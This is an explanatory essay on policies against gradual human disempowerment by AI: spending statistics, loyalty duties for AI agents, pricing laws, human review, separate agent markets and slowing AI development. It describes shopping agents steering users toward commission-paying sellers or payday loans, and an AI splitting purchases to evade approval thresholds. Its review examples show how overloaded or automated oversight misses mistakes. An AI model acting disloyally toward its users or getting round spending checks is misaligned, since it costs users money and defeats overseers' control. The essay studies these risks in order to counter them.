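Kulveit and colleagues propose new economic statistics. One would measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. Others would track how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth is divided between industries that rely on AI and industries that rely on people.

Growth figures would not reveal the problem, because growth could speed up as people lost control of spending. In the earlier 20-year example, the whole economy would grow by about 4 per cent in the first year and by about 19 per cent a year by the end, when people would direct only 28 per cent of spending.

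Consumer price indexes wouldn't reveal it either, because they cover what households buy, not the chips an automated company buys for its own expansion. The indexes do include rents, but cheaper fridges and clothes could hide rising rents for years.

Nobody yet estimates how much spending humans direct. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, note that there are no comparable worldwide data on delegated tasks or human overrides, so they measure preconditions instead, such as investment in AI, the number of industrial robots and data centres' electricity use.

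A statistics office could start with a sample of payments and ask whether a person had set the purpose of each and could have chosen otherwise. Like GDP, the statistic would need to count only final purchases, leaving out those that companies make only to fill somebody's order. Suppose Maria buys a grinder for $80, the maker's software buys its motor for $30, and the motor company's software buys $10 worth of steel. Counting every payment would attribute a third of the spending to machines, although all of it serves Maria's order.

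Sampling error would be manageable. If people directed about 90 per cent of spending, a sample of 14,000 payments a year would give the office roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall of one percentage point in that share. Investment would be harder to classify. The office would have to find out who decided to build a data centre and why, and companies could attribute the decision to a person who had only signed the form.

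A more direct test, based on Chin and colleagues' definition of control, is whether people can change what happens to something they are meant to control. If shareholders vote to cut spending on new data centres by 10 per cent and a year later it has fallen by only 4 per cent, they have some control over that spending, but less than their legal rights suggest.

### Agents that owe loyalty to the buyer

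Estate agents and stockbrokers often have a legal duty to put their clients' interests first. Extending this duty to AI agents would address the stage where machines choose and buy for people. The duty does not currently cover conversational AI, according to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026). AI providers also generally don't accept it in their contracts with consumers, according to Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026).

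*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a shopping agent whose provider has a deal with the more expensive of two sellers. Suppose one shop sells Maria's grinder for $80, while another sells it for $92 and pays the provider a 20 per cent commission. The AI shopping service Daydream receives commission at that rate. The agent buys the grinder for $92, and the provider earns $18.40. Maria is pleased because she was willing to pay $100, but she has paid $12 more than she needed to.

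*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that agency law would treat Maria's lost benefit as a harm even though she got what she asked for. The duty would also cover her personal information. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that agents may use such information for marketing or training new models.

A regulator could test an agent's loyalty by sending it the same request many times, changing which seller pays the commission, and checking whether the agent tends to choose that seller. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes a project in which Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, is developing prototypes of loyal agents with Stanford University. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* says such an agent should act in ways its user can understand and resist hidden kickbacks.

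There is more evidence of the problem than of the remedy. *Lindsay Owens Asks “How Do We Stop AI Agents”*, a page from the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, describes a study from the University of Washington and Princeton. The study found that agents more often suggested expensive products, and risky ones such as payday loans, after ads were added to ChatGPT. Nobody has shown that a legal duty would prevent this across a whole market.

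Even a loyal agent would have to guess what Maria meant by "a good grinder". A duty to serve her best interests could also conflict with her right to choose. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* describes agents that would consider users' health and respond differently to people in distress. Such agents might protect someone during a reckless spending spree, but one that refused to order cigarettes would take a decision away from its user. A law could limit this danger by letting agents warn their users or suggest a delay, but not overrule them.

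### Training on considered judgements

Systems that maximise clicks or viewing time can miss what people want, or change it. *Full-Stack Alignment* traces how this happens in social media. A user wants meaningful connection, but the platform measures engagement, the company reports daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. These measures leave out much of what the user cared about.

The paper proposes that AI systems record what people value and why, and keep those values separate from passing impulses. One method, Moral Graph Elicitation, begins with a language model interviewing people. In one case, the model asks how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people first say that ChatGPT should tell her to follow the Bible. When the model asks what they would pay attention to when making such a choice, they mention things like whether she can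 talk to a mentor with more life experience.

Participants then judge whether somebody would become wiser by following one of these values instead of another in that situation. A program combines their judgements into a network to find the values that people consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that an AI trained on the result would make people better off.

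*Full-Stack Alignment* also suggests changing how companies get paid. An AI intermediary could bargain on behalf of thousands of users and pay suppliers according to how much they benefited those users, by the users' own standards. A gym, for example, would earn more if its members stayed active and healthy, instead of collecting fees from people who never came.

The intermediary would still need a proxy for benefit. In the earlier video example, effort $x$ spent on grabbing attention gave viewers a true value of $10x - x^2$. A service paid for engagement chose $x = 10$, which left viewers with nothing. Suppose an intermediary pays according to a survey instead, but grabbing attention also inflates the answers by $g$ points for each unit of effort. The service then maximises

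$$10x - x^2 + gx$$

For values of $g$ up to 10, it chooses $x = 5 + g/2$, and viewers get a true value of $25 - g^2/4$. They get 21 of a possible 25 when $g$ is 4, but are back to zero when $g$ is 10. A better proxy can help a lot, but only while companies can't easily manipulate it.

The paper also considers higher taxes on activity that does little for people, such as zero-sum financial speculation. Officials would struggle to decide which activity to tax, because some financial bets protect the people who make them. A coffee grower, for example, might sell next year's harvest at a fixed price to avoid ruin if prices fall. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes its approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

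### Laws on automated pricing

American states have begun to regulate what automated sellers may do. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a law firm's guide, separates laws about competitors' data from laws about customers' personal data. These had taken effect by early December 2026:

| State | In force since | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 10 November 2025 | Sellers must disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price |
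| California | 1 January 2026 | Companies may not use a shared algorithm based on competitors' data as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce others into adopting its prices |
| Connecticut | 1 January 2026 | Landlords may not use software that draws on competitors' private data to advise them on rents or empty flats |
| Maryland | 1 October 2026 | Large food shops and food delivery services may not use personal data to charge a particular customer more for most groceries, with some exceptions |

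New York can fine companies up to $1,000 for each violation of its algorithmic pricing law, according to Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026). MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws* reports that industry groups argued the law's required notice violated their freedom of speech, but a federal judge upheld it.

Broader bans on personalised prices take effect in Connecticut and New Jersey in the summer of 2027. Seattle passed one in October 2026, and New York City's council approved another in November by 44 votes to 5, according to *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026). A similar statewide bill in New York was still waiting for the governor's signature.

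Lawmakers are acting on limited public evidence. Smalley describes a reporter who changed a web browser's location and found that the same New York hotel rooms cost more for customers in San Francisco than for those in Phoenix. A whistleblower also claimed that a ride-sharing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. The FTC says it lacks the authority to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances.

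Even if Maria were notified that an algorithm had used her data, she wouldn't know how much extra she was paying. *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing*, from the policy institute Center for American Progress, argues that the FTC should also limit how companies use such data. But a shop can get around some limits by raising its normal price to $100 and giving each customer a different discount. New Jersey's law is meant to prevent this by requiring discounts to follow published criteria that apply equally to everyone.

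The laws also leave large gaps. California's law would probably not apply to two grinder shops whose separate programs learned to keep prices high, because the shops would have no shared algorithm and no agreement. Connecticut's rent law covers private data, but pricing programs can often learn from public prices. Even a complete ban on unfair prices would protect people only as buyers and wouldn't give them more say over what automated companies built for themselves.

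### Requiring a person's approval

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could require human oversight of critical decisions. This would address the stage at which companies hand control to AI. It would be most useful for decisions that are hard to undo, such as clearing a forest, and less useful for purchases a company can return, such as motors.

The difficulty is the number of decisions. Suppose a company's AI makes 2,000 decisions a day, of which 20 are serious mistakes. One reviewer works for eight hours and needs ten minutes to understand a decision properly, so she can read 48. If she has to approve all 2,000, she has about 14 seconds for each. Suppose careful reading catches 90 per cent of mistakes and a quick look catches 10 per cent:

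| How the company reviews decisions | Mistakes caught each day |
|---|---|
| One reviewer glances at all 2,000 | 2 |
| One reviewer reads 48 chosen at random | Fewer than 1 |
| One reviewer reads the 48 that software flags, which include 15 of the mistakes | 13 or 14 |
| 42 reviewers read everything | 18 |

A law requiring a person to sign off on each of 2,000 decisions would provide very little oversight. Flagging the riskiest decisions for review works far better, but it makes people depend on the software that does the flagging. If that software misses the same problems as the system it checks, the reviewer may never see the worst mistakes.

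The company could hire the other 41 reviewers at $400 a day each. They would cost $16,400 a day and catch four or five more mistakes, so hiring them would be worthwhile if a typical mistake cost more than about $3,600. If the number of decisions then doubled every year, the company would need more than 1,300 reviewers after five years.

Requiring human approval only for purchases above $1 million, for example, could keep the number of approvals manageable. But an AI could make 101 purchases of $10,000 instead, so the rule would also have to limit total spending. Even then, people could lose influence through millions of small decisions that no sensible reviewer would reject, so approval is better suited to preventing a single disastrous decision than this gradual loss.

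### Separate markets for AI agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose building markets for AI agents that are partly separated from the rest of the economy. They consider human review of each transaction inadequate for agents that make thousands of decisions in an instant. Their proposal would address the stage at which automated buyers and sellers deal mostly with one another.

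Their monitoring system has three levels:

1. AI overseers watch the market, enforce basic rules and flag suspicious activity.
2. Automated systems freeze the accounts or payments involved and collect the relevant records, much as circuit breakers pause a stock exchange.
3. Human experts decide the most complex, unusual or important cases.

Each agent would have a digital identity and signed credentials, such as proof that it had completed earlier sales honestly. A regulator could revoke the credentials of an agent that broke the rules. Cryptography could also protect buyers. Maria's agent could prove that it had enough money for a grinder without revealing her $100 limit.

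The agents might use their own currency. Suppose they hold 100 million credits worth $1 each and can exchange at most 2 million a day for dollars. If a fault gave some agents far too many credits, people would have a day to respond before the agents could take more than $2 million out of the market.

Credits could also make some markets more equal. Tomašev and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people bidding for resources with equal amounts of money. If everyone's agent received the same number of credits, two agents that wanted the same holiday flat could bid for it, and the one that gave way could receive credits to use for something its owner cared about more. Richer people would then not have more penny votes than others. But early studies suggest that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals, so equal credits might still produce unequal results.

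Separation is hard to maintain because it depends on what everyone does. If trading in dollars is faster, companies will want their agents to do it, and no single company can stop the others. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect that, without a deliberate effort, agents will trade in an economy closely tied to the human one. Complete separation would also be useless, since agents have to buy things that people need. They recommend small trials, such as managing a university's electricity or a farming district's water. Until such trials take place, there is little evidence of how well the oversight would work.

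### Reducing the pressure to compete

Most of these measures cost money, so a company that adopts them alone may lose business to one that doesn't. Rules that apply to every company would remove that disadvantage. In the earlier example of seven companies that laid off one another's customers, each automated 65 per cent of its jobs, although they would all have earned more at 35 per cent. If the government charged $30 a day for every automated job, which is what each layoff costs the other six in lost sales, each company would choose to stop at 35 per cent. The charge would fail if customers could easily buy from a foreign company that didn't pay it.

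Competition policy could help people choose whom their agents work for. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) warn in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that the companies that dominate online platforms also want to build or steer the leading agents. Regulators could require platforms to admit agents that work only for their users. Tomašev and colleagues also want open technical standards, so that agents from different companies can deal with one another.

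But more competition can also weaken human control. As the layoff example suggests, breaking up a dominant company might give shoppers more choice while pushing its successors to automate faster. Competition law can also discourage companies from agreeing to keep people in charge. Governments could allow agreements about human oversight while still banning those about prices, but they would have to make sure that companies didn't use talks about oversight to agree on prices.

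Limits on the pace of AI development would give people more time to make these measures work. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

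These calls mainly concern AI research and safety, not consumer markets, but they could still affect consumers indirectly. If each generation of AI took 180 days to build, a 90-day wait between generations would stretch five generations from about two and a half years to about three and a half, giving companies and governments about another year to adapt. But the wait itself would not stop companies from using existing models to replace managers or make purchases. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would benefit from rules that held back their rivals.

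### The cost of acting too early

Opponents of such rules can point out that the rules would have large and fairly certain costs, while gradual disempowerment may never happen. If limits on automation reduced annual growth from 5 per cent to 4 per cent, the economy after 20 years would be about 17 per cent smaller than it would have been without them. Some of the lost output might have been new medicines or cheaper food for people who now have too little. AI agents still make very few purchases, and AI has had little overall effect on pay and jobs.

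One reply is that by the time there is proof, people may no longer have the power to respond. Suppose a permanent loss of control would be as bad as losing half of all future income. A rule that cost 1 per cent of income would then be worth having if it reduced the chance of that loss by more than two percentage points. Nobody knows whether any of these rules would reduce it that much. The calculation supports starting with cheap measures that would be useful anyway, such as better statistics and shopping agents that act in the buyer's interest, but it doesn't by itself justify a rule that costs 17 per cent of output.

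Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that limits on AI would often sacrifice potential value, and that the more value a limit sacrificed, the harder companies would try to evade it. If only some countries adopted such limits, the most powerful economies might be the ones whose people had lost the most influence. They therefore expect limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. They also want to strengthen people's influence directly, through faster democratic processes and AI delegates that could argue for people's interests as fast as other machines operate. But they doubt that giving voters more direct power would be enough, since AI could also influence what voters believe.

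The summary of "Gradual Disempowerment" says that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that nobody has a compelling picture of how very capable AI could fit into society while people kept meaningful influence. For example, nobody has worked out how millions of voters or shareholders could direct automated companies' investments when machines make most of the decisions.
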